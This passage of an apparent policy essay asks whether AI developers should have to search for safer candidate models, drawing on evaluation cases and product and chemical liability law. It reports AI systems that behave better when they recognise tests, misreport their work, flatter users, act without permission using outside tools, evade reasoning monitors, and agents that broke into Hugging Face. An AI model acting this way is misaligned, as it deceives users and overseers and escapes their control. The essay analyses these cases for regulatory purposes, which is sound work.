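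Even a perfect test can mislead a developer that runs it too early. Jose and Stastny trained a model on synthetic documents, and it then described reward hacking much as they had intended, even under hostile questioning. After the next stage of training, it was more misaligned than models that had never been trained on the documents, so a developer that had picked it for its answers would have ended up with a worse model. Developers should therefore choose between models using tests run after all training has finished.

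### Models that recognise tests

Using more prompts and fresh prompts corrects for luck, but it doesn't help if a model behaves better because it recognises that it is in a test. Models have shown signs of this for some time. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told researchers it thought they were testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses the problem, including cases in which the model reasons about how a grader will score it. The system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra also reports signs that the model could tell when it was being evaluated.

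An informal experiment shows how much a model's score can change when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Starting the instructions with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and this result comes from a single task, so peralice calls it very tentative.

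On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Gray Swan gives both models the same rate of 4.1%, so a developer choosing between two candidates with these results would see a difference on only one of the tests. peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 had mainly become better at avoiding obvious traps, since it seemed to lie about its work and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5.

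A search could do harm if some candidates recognise safety tests and behave better in them. Suppose Candidate A misbehaves in 10% of conversations, both in tests and in real use. Candidate B misbehaves in 20% of real conversations, but it recognises most tests and misbehaves in only 5% of them. A developer that follows the test scores will choose B, which misbehaves twice as often as A in real use. Africa and Mani's result also applies here. If the candidates with the best safety scores tend to be those that recognise tests and behave worse in use, adding candidates makes the developer more likely to pick a bad one.

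Nobody has shown that this happens in practice, and a model that recognises a test doesn't always behave worse outside it. As a precaution, a developer can build tests from records of real use. It can also run each test with and without a clear sign that it is a test, as peralice did, and distrust any candidate whose behaviour changes sharply. But if the developer selects candidates by the size of that change, it may favour models that recognise the tests even without the sign.

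### Failures too rare to appear

Some of the worst harms may never appear in testing. If a model passes n tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A model that never fails on 300 test prompts could still fail in about one conversation in a hundred. OpenAI similarly cautioned in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

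Models that behave identically can also diverge when conditions change. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained small agents with different seeds and proved that some of them took the same action in every situation they could reach. These agents still relied on different information to decide. When the researchers changed the environment, a group of these agents deciding together could be more reliable than any one of them. A developer therefore can't assume that candidates with identical test results are interchangeable. Nobody can prove that two large language models always behave identically, because their possible conversations are practically unlimited.

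Suppose one candidate model does something catastrophic in one conversation out of 100,000, and another does so in one out of a million. On a test of 10,000 prompts, the more dangerous candidate has a 90% chance of producing no catastrophes, and the safer one a 99% chance. The developer would probably see no catastrophes from either and have no reason to prefer one. If the chosen model handled a million conversations a day, the wrong choice would mean about ten catastrophes a day instead of one.

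## How OpenAI chose among candidate models

A developer that has measured the safety of its candidates still has to decide which one, if any, to release. Companies rarely describe how they choose, but two decisions at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, became public in some detail. In April 2025 it released a model version that some of its staff had doubts about, then withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it shelved a flagship model weeks from release.

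### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The company updated the model every few months with new post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one model.

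*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives the fullest account of the candidates. It is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested them, giving different versions to different users and comparing their reactions. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

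OpenAI also asked Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, to try HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, although a competitor, Anthropic, had developed such a test in 2022.

OpenAI released HH anyway. The company says it had to weigh the subjective doubts of a few expert testers against good test scores and positive reactions from users, and that it sided with the users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

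The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team raised the issue outside the formal test. But the difference would matter in court, because a company that overrode a specific warning is more clearly at fault than one that ignored vague unease. A duty to record would have required OpenAI to write down the objection, and its reasons for overruling it, before the release.

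The cause was in post-training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so a search that compared only the separate changes could have missed the problem. A developer therefore needs to test the combined model.

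OpenAI finished rolling out HH on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained of absurd flattery. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because reverting further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG remained in use until August, when OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 its default. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and some families sued. HH was the default for only a few days, so it probably explains few of these cases. The decision to keep GG may have mattered more than the release of HH,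 though it received much less attention.

### Whether a duty to search would have helped

OpenAI had already made and compared many versions, its staff had noticed the problem, and GG was available as a fallback. A law that only required the company to train more candidates would have changed very little, because the failure was in how OpenAI chose among the ones it had.

A duty to adopt the safer of two equally good models looks more promising, but OpenAI could have argued that no other candidate equalled HH, which had won the user tests. However, users liked HH partly because it flattered them, so the harm itself raised the performance score. Black and colleagues would not let a lender define performance simply as revenue, and a regulator would need a similar rule against counting daily return visits. If performance meant only correct and useful answers, GG or another finalist might have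 qualified as equally good. Even then, the other finalists may have been just as sycophantic as HH, since nobody has published their scores.

It is harder to say whether the duty would have applied to the decision to keep GG. An older version would have been less sycophantic but worse at mathematics, science and coding, so the duty would have applied only if the equivalence margin was wide enough for the two versions to count as equally capable. OpenAI has not disclosed how much capability it would have lost by using the older version.

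The requirement to measure the harm before deployment is the most useful part of Black and colleagues' proposal here. A sycophancy test would have given the uneasy staff a score to weigh against the user ratings. A law written in early 2025 might not have listed sycophancy among the harms to test for, but the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Lawmakers could require developers to test candidates against their own published standards, but developers would then have a reason to publish vaguer ones.

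Choosing the safer model also hurt OpenAI commercially. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A developer under that kind of pressure can't be relied on to keep choosing the safer candidate voluntarily.

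Before the rollback, OpenAI had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress. After that, it promised that deception and similar problems could block a release even when it could not measure them precisely and users liked the model.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best-known use of that power came seventeen months later. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been aiming to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026).

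Zeff (2026) reported OpenAI's reasons for dropping the model in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

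OpenAI applied a minimum safety standard, as in the version of Shihab and colleagues' method that sets a safety level first, and gave up some capability as a result, so it was not choosing between equally capable models. A duty to search would have required less. The obvious alternative, GPT-6 Astra, was already on the market but less capable, so OpenAI could have looked for a safer version as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra, found none, and lawfully released GPT-6.1 Astra. A minimum standard works better for a model that is too dangerous to release.

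OpenAI both set that minimum and judged whether the model met it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

### What GPT-6.2 Astra shows

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The public evidence doesn't establish that it is the same model as GPT-6.1 Astra with safer behaviour, so it isn't a clear example of choosing a safer model among equally capable ones. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

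Two other documents only hint at how OpenAI made the new model. On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run that it had paused after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but it did not connect the run to either version number. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so the later Astra models may share much of their training data. GPT-6.2 Astra could still be a later checkpoint of the same run, the same base model with new post-training, or a model from a separate run.

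The comparisons OpenAI highlighted were with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model it had released. The table's capability result comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Its safety findings come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and from the model's system card, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's safety tests.

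| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Multi-step professional tasks | 5.2 points higher, at less than a third of the cost |
| Most alignment tests | About the same |
| Simulated workplace tasks | Fewer improper actions |
| Reporting on its work | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse at first, then partly corrected |
| Monitoring of its reasoning | Better at evading monitors in some tests |

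The finding about obstacles is awkward for OpenAI, which had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest about its work than its predecessor. OpenAI then released a model that was also less forthcoming in one respect, which its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers in a section entitled "Blocker Deception". The two decisions may well be consistent, since the new problem appeared in only two tests and OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce it. But an outsider would need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests to judge, and there seems to be no public comparison of the two models.

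Mowshowitz interprets the similar alignment scores less favourably. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, so he expects its scores to be more misleading. An equal score would then mean that the new model is less safe.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited only 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra model. Meanwhile, they could use GPT-6 Astra and some cheaper models that OpenAI released under the 6.1 name. The shelving may not account for the whole delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, and says that stricter requirements are slowing releases generally. OpenAI may also have intended all along to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This is mildly encouraging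 evidence that rejecting a model causes little delay when a successor is close behind, but it doesn't show what a search for safer versions would require.

### A weakness that an outside tester found

The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra came closer to a search among equally capable models. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses whether AI could help people misuse biology, received early access on 26 October. In one test, SecureBio asks a model to help evade the screening that companies use to catch dangerous orders for synthetic DNA. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that the first variant refused only 2.1% of requests with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.

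SecureBio reported this on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. With the filters off, the new variant refused every request. The four variants SecureBio tested scored between about 59% and 62% on a test of virology knowledge, not counting questions the model refused to answer. OpenAI therefore corrected a serious weakness in about a week, with little apparent loss of knowledge.

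The variants shared one underlying checkpoint and differed in their safeguards, so OpenAI was repairing a model rather than choosing between training runs. Ordinary users would not have seen the weakness, because every variant with the full safeguards refused all the requests. It still mattered, because an attacker might get around the filters and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. The result is relevant to a duty to search because it suggests that easily made variants of one model can differ greatly in safety, and that an outsider with the right test can find a problem in time for the developer to fix it.

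However, outside testers may not see the final version. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch. He gave this as a reason some early reviewers had found the models frustrating to work with. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before launch. The late changes may not have affected safety, but a rule requiring outside testing would need to specify how much a developer could change a model afterwards without repeating the tests.

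### What outsiders can verify

Anyone with access to a released model can test how it behaves, but without the rejected candidates, outsiders can't determine whether the developer had an equally capable but safer version. The public knows about HH because users complained and employees talked to reporters, and about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI confirmed its decision and Jain gave an interview. Outsiders can't test either model.

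The cases that become public are also unlikely to be typical. A company looks responsible when it announces that it refused to release a dangerous model, but it gets no such benefit from announcing that it passed over a safer one, especially if the rejected model could become evidence against it.

Published scores are also hard to compare because a model can change while keeping its name. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says that its figures for previously launched models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. A useful record of a search would therefore have to identify the exact model version that produced each result.

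Inspectors could examine unreleased candidate models without making them public. OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees and a procedure for disputes. Assessors with that kind of access could run the same tests on a released model and the versions OpenAI rejected, and ask staff whether the company had overruled any objections. They could run those tests only if OpenAI gave them the rejected versions, which no general US rule requires it to keep.

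## Safer-alternative rules in product and chemical law

Outsiders can't compare OpenAI's released models with the ones it rejected, but two older bodies of safety law already involve comparing what a company made with something safer it could have made. In product liability, a court makes the comparison after an injury. Some chemical laws require companies to make it themselves by looking for safer substances or processes.

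### How courts compare a product with a safer design

A lawnmower has a manufacturing defect if it left the factory with a loose blade, and a design defect if every mower of that model lacks a guard. To identify a design defect, most American courts look for a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible design that would have reduced the foreseeable harm at acceptable cost. This test appears in section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential 1998 summary of the law. Its two drafters, Henderson and Twerski, explain in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* that the requirement came from existing case law and was already the majority position.

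Courts decide what is reasonable by weighing risk against utility. *Operational Agency* (2026) traces this practice to a formula by Judge Learned Hand, under which a company is careless if

B < P × L

B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. A precaution rarely removes all the risk, so in practice B has to be compared with the reduction in expected loss. Suppose that one in 1,000 mowers causes a $50,000 injury, and that a guard would reduce this to one in 5,000. The guard would prevent an average of $40 in injuries per mower, so a manufacturer that left it out to save $20 would probably lose in court.

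The safer design doesn't have to perform equally well, unlike a less discriminatory alternative under the stricter standards. A guard might make the mower heavier, and the court would weigh that drawback against the injuries prevented. If courts treated AI models the same way, they would not need an equivalence margin, because a large gain in safety could justify a moderate loss of capability. But the comparison covers the whole product, so an alternative that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury doesn't qualify if it creates other dangers that are just as serious. For instance, a developer could defend a flattering model by showing that the less flattering version was much easier to jailbreak.

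A company also can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors do the same thing. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale after missing forecasts that would have sent them to shelter, because they had no working radio receivers. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but Hand held the owner liable. Receivers were cheap, and he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Under the Restatement, too, an alternative design can qualify even if no manufacturer has used it. By the same principle, an AI developer would not be excused from searching for safer models because no other developer does so.

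The plaintiff usually has to present the alternative, as she does at the third step of a discrimination case. Expert testimony can be enough, without a prototype, if it shows that the manufacturer could practically have adopted the design at the time of sale. She doesn't have to show that the manufacturer knew of the design and refused it. An employer may avoid liability under *Jones* if nobody has told it about an alternative, but a manufacturer can be liable for not using a safer design that it never looked for. Product liability therefore already gives companies some of the incentive that a duty to search is meant to create.

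California places more of the burden on the company. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), falling lumber hit Ray Barker as he scrambled out of an unstable loader. The state's Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or they can show that the design caused the injury. In the second case, the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court put this burden on the manufacturer because it has most of the technical evidence. Black and colleagues make much the same argument about lenders and their models.

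FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts* favours the Restatement's approach because that approach would require plaintiffs to propose a better design and would stop juries from relying on subjective expectations. The difference matters for AI because many chatbot suits are in California.

### What the chatbot suits allege

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleged, among other things, that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury compared the app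 with a safer one.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine blame ChatGPT for his suicide in April 2025. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but ChatGPT never ended the conversations, although it flatly refused requests for copyrighted text. If that is right, OpenAI had already built the safer feature and was using it for copyright, a less serious problem.

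Seven more suits followed in November 2025. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the alternatives they propose are refusing to continue conversations about self-harm, directing users in a crisis to real help, and adding guardrails already in use elsewhere. In one case, ChatGPT allegedly told a young man that it was handing the conversation to a human, then carried on.

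A later suit, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges defective design under both strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, and negligence, which does. Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI in June 2026. But the main allegation reported in the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) is that OpenAI concealed the risks, which can be proved without showing that a safer design was available.

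Nearly all of these plaintiffs propose adding a feature to the model rather than using a different version of it. The best-known alternative version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored in April 2025, was also sycophantic.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns a different kind of harm. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The agents attacked during OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluation, not while a customer was using them, so a test that compares designs at the time of sale fits the case poorly. Ordinary negligence fits better, but the obvious precaution would then be a more secure test environment, not a different model.

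No court appears to have ruled yet on whether GPT-4o had a defective design, or whether any of the proposed alternatives was reasonable. California has grouped many of the cases as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a "software-based service" and not a product, according to the National Law Review. If the courts agree, the plaintiffs may have to rely on negligence.

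The National Law Review also suggests that alternative-design arguments may not suit generative AI, because nobody can trace a particular response to a specific piece of programming. Model multiplicity partly answers this objection, since a plaintiff doesn't need to explain why one version encourages self-harm if she can show that another version, given the same conversations, does so much less often.

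### Whether a seed or a checkpoint counts as a design

No court seems to have considered whether another version of the same model is an alternative design. Some scholars have addressed similar questions. *Operational Agency* treats filters, guardrails and human oversight as the precautions to weigh, and *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) gives algorithms audited for race and gender bias as an example of a reasonable alternative design.

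A developer's choice of which trained model to release looks very much like a design decision, because every user gets a copy of that model. The developer might argue, unconvincingly, that bad behaviour produced by an unlucky random seed is a manufacturing defect, since nobody chose it. That argument could also backfire, because a company is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, and the plaintiff does not have to show that a safer alternative existed.

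The harder problem is proof.

| Proposed alternative | Likely to count as a design | What the plaintiff could show |
|---|---|---|
| An added safeguard, such as ending conversations about self-harm | Yes | That it works in this product or a similar one |
| A different training recipe | Yes | That it has made comparable models safer |
| A saved checkpoint or variant the developer had tested | Probably | The developer's own test results |
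| A model from a seed that nobody has trained | Doubtful | Very little |

Experts can predict how a guard will change a mower's safety, but not how a model trained from an untried seed will behave, and no ordinary plaintiff could afford to train a frontier model to find out. A candidate model that the developer had already trained is a much better alternative for a plaintiff to cite, because its existence proves that the developer could have deployed it. As in discrimination law, keeping records is therefore risky for the developer, since plaintiffs could use them as evidence.

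The *Garcia* ruling creates another difficulty. If a court separates defects in an app from the ideas or expressions in it, the lack of an age check clearly counts as a defect in the app, but the failure to use a version of the model that differs only in what it writes may not.

Causation may be an even greater obstacle. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous encouragement in 5 of every 1,000 conversations with vulnerable users, and an equally capable candidate model does so in 3. The candidate would have prevented only 40% of the injuries, but a plaintiff normally has to show that the alternative would more likely than not have prevented her own. Every injured user would therefore lose unless something about her conversation made prevention more likely. On this reasoning, product liability would apply only when the alternative would have cut the harm by more than half. A duty that applied before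 release wouldn't have this gap, because a regulator could count the reduction across all users.

### A federal bill and a European directive

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would settle whether AI systems are products or services by classifying them as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Its test for defective design closely follows the Restatement. In the text reproduced by Congress.wiki, the claimant must prove that the developer could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks "by the adoption of a reasonable alternative design", and that omitting this design made the product not reasonably safe. The comparison applies to the time of sale or distribution, so a better method invented later wouldn't count.

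Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that the AI LEAD Act would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue, including over harms that occurred before it passed. The bill has made little progress. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* shows that the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still lists it as introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

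The bill would give developers a reason to look for safer designs without telling them how to search or what to record. How strongly they respond may depend on how much they stand to lose. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) analyses an economic model in which a company supplies a medical AI tool and doctors face liability for relying on it. The company makes the tool equally accurate for two types of patient only when the liability is large enough. When liability is low, raising it can widen the gap in how often doctors use the tool for each type. The result is theoretical, but it shows that a weak liability rule can change how people use a product without changing its design.

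The European Union's new Product Liability Directive gives safer alternatives less weight. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, a product isn't defective just because a better product or update is already on the market or arrives later.

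A claimant in Europe therefore couldn't win merely by showing that a safer version of a chatbot existed, but she could use that as evidence of how safe people can expect a chatbot to be. The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant documents, presumably including tests of rejected candidates. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product is defective. In some respects the directive helps an injured user more than the American rule, under which the plaintiff has to identify a better design to win.

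### Chemical laws that require a search

Product liability only encourages companies to search for safer alternatives, while several chemical laws require them to. These laws differ mainly in what a company must do with the results.

| Law | Who must search | Whether adoption is compulsory | What compliance involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act (1989) | Plants in listed industries with at least ten full-time workers and large amounts of listed chemicals | No | A plan every two years, approval by a certified planner, and an annual fee |
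| New Jersey's reviews of inherently safer technology (2008) | Plants with large quantities of the most dangerous chemicals | No, but they must justify rejecting an option | A technical review, repeated periodically |
| California's Safer Consumer Products rules (2013) | Makers of products that the state lists because of a particular chemical | Not automatically, but the state can restrict or ban the product | An analysis of alternatives in two stages |
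| The federal safer-technology rule (2024) | About 1,500 refineries and chemical plants | Only for about 660 of them | An estimated $214 million a year for the whole industry, mostly for new equipment |

Massachusetts has the longest record. In 2024 its law covered 425 facilities, which used 130 listed chemicals, according to the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection's *Reporting Year 2024 Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* (2026). Every two years a company must review how and why it uses each chemical, identify ways to reduce its use or waste, and work out which would save money. The company does not have to adopt any of them, though the department reports that many do.

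The company keeps the plan rather than submitting it to the state for approval. A state-certified planner must approve it, and the department audits several plans a year. Fees based on the number of workers and chemicals fund free confidential advice and a university institute that tests safer substitutes. After several rounds of planning, a company can plan to save energy or water instead, because repeated searches eventually find less.

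### What the Massachusetts figures show

The state calls the program "a resounding success". The reductions since 2007 are large, but they are smaller without the state's adjustment for a 63% rise in production.

| Change from 2007 to 2024 | Adjusted for production | Actual quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Use of toxic chemicals | −71% | −53% |
| Toxic waste generated in production | −59% | −33% |
| Releases at the site | −84% | −74% |
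| Transfers to other sites for treatment | −35% | +6% |

The adjustment is reasonable, because a plant that doubles its output without using more solvent has become less wasteful. But neither column isolates the effect of the law. One company, Styrolution, accounted for more than a quarter of all reported use in 2007 and stopped operating in the state in 2014. Without it, actual use fell by at most 37% rather than 53%. The figures cover only chemicals and industries whose reporting rules did not change, which removes another source of error, but manufacturing may also have become cleaner for reasons unrelated to planning.

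Better evidence comes from comparing states. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied just over 31,000 manufacturing plants during a period when 14 states adopted laws of this kind. The laws required plants to review their processes and set goals for reducing risk, but let them choose the goals and methods. Plants subject to the laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

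This comparison accounts for national trends because plants in every state faced the same federal laws. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 significantly affected toxic releases, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the state laws' effect. But Bennear's study was not an experiment. States that passed such laws may have differed in other ways, and plants report their own releases. It is still the best evidence that requiring plants to search for safer alternatives can reduce harm, even if they don't have to adopt what they find.

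### Searches for rarer hazards and unknown substitutes

New Jersey's reviews deal with accidents, which are much harder to count than routine pollution. A plant has to consider using less of a dangerous chemical, replacing it, handling it under milder conditions, or simplifying the process. In 2019 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that accident rates in places with programs like New Jersey's were no lower than the national rate, and treated this as a reason to repeal a federal requirement. But in 2022 it decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion.

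The later view is sounder. Suppose a law cut accidents from two a year to one. A researcher would need about 23 years of records from before the law and 23 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A law to prevent AI catastrophes would face the same problem, so a regulator would have to judge it by something more frequent, such as failures in testing.

Under California's rules, the state lists a product with the chemical that causes concern, such as paint strippers containing methylene chloride. The manufacturer must then remove the chemical, withdraw the product from the state or analyse the alternatives. In an analysis, the manufacturer first screens possible substitutes, then compares the promising ones in detail, including their own hazards. After the analysis, the state can require more research, restrict the product or ban it.

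In 2023 California listed car tyres containing 6PPD, a chemical that keeps rubber from cracking but forms a compound that kills coho salmon. Nobody knew of a good substitute. Tyre manufacturers carried out the first stage together and submitted it in 2024. They identified several chemicals that deserved more study, but none that was ready to use. Making competitors share the cost of a search was useful, but the rule could not guarantee that they would find anything. There seems to be no study of how much harm the state's rules have prevented overall.

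### The federal rule of 2024 and its likely repeal

The EPA's 2024 rule went further than the state laws. It required all refineries and chemical plants with the processes it covered to look for safer technology. Three groups also had to assess whether the safest options were practicable and install at least one protective measure, such as a blast wall, or other measures that reduced the risk as much. These were plants within a mile of another such plant, refineries that used hydrofluoric acid to make high-octane petrol, and plants that had an accident after their last hazard review.

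The rule has had no measurable effect because companies have until May 2027 to comply, and the present administration wants to repeal most of it before then. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed in February, would abolish the duty to install safer measures and would no longer require existing plants to search for safer alternatives. New processes would still need an initial search, and that requirement would expand from two industries to every industry with the most hazardous class of process.

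In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) predicted a final rule by the end of the year. In late September, Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* still described the repeal as a proposal, and the agency does not appear to have finalised it since. The repeal would be the second, since the EPA first adopted a search requirement in 2017 and dropped it in 2019. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) notes that every version has led to significant litigation. Companies have good reason to wait when the duty changes with each administration.

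The EPA's main argument for repeal is cost. It estimates that the three steps together would cost the plants that must install measures $208.9 million a year. Accidents at those plants caused an average of $277.6 million a year in damage that the EPA could put a price on. The rule would have to prevent about 75% of that damage to pay for itself, and the EPA knows of no data suggesting that it would. This is a serious objection to compulsory installation, but it is weaker than it looks because the damage figure leaves out some losses, and ten years of records may not include the worst accident that the rule is meant to prevent.

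The agency also argues that existing rules work, citing a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. That decline began before the 2024 duty took effect, so any further decline after a search duty begins can't be credited entirely to the duty. The number of accidents may also be the wrong measure. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), reports that releases that injured or killed people recently increased by nearly 50%. Both claims can be true if minor accidents became rarer while harmful ones became more common.

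The EPA points out that most accidents with effects beyond the site happened at plants that would not have had to install anything. But the 662 plants subject to the installation requirement made up only 6% of the total and had 27% of these accidents. They were about six times as likely to have one as other plants, partly because a past accident was one of the criteria for inclusion.

The EPA also warns that if plants must install what they find practicable, they may avoid considering expensive options that would work better. Lenders have the same incentive not to look. Yet the agency maintains that assessing options without installing any "would not provide benefits". Bennear's results count against that claim, at least for pollution. A plant that wastes less solvent saves money straight away, so it may act on what it finds without being required to. It has less reason to install a blast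 wall voluntarily, because the wall costs money and may never be needed.

### What carries over to AI

The chemical laws suggest that a duty to search without a duty to adopt is most likely to work when the safer option is also cheaper. Developers may likewise have a commercial reason to adopt some AI safety improvements. For example, customers don't want a programming agent that cheats on its tests, so a developer that found a more honest version would benefit from deploying it. Sycophancy is different, because users preferred the more flattering version of GPT-4o. When a harmful trait makes a product more popular, leaving adoption voluntary would probably achieve much less than it did in Massachusetts.

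Chemical companies and AI developers also incur most of their costs at different stages. The EPA estimates that the initial search would cost about $12,000 a year for each of the 1,500 plants, while safer measures would cost about $255,000 a year for each plant that had to install them. Replacing a single unit that uses hydrofluoric acid can cost up to $900 million. Making adoption optional therefore spares a chemical company most of the expense, but it would save an AI developer very little because most of the developer's expense is the search itself.

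Chemical companies also usually search among known substitutes. A refinery can replace hydrofluoric acid with sulfuric acid, which other refineries already use and whose risks engineers can describe in advance. A safer language model may not exist until someone trains it, and the developer learns how it behaves only by testing it. In that respect, searching for a safer model is more like searching for a replacement for 6PPD.

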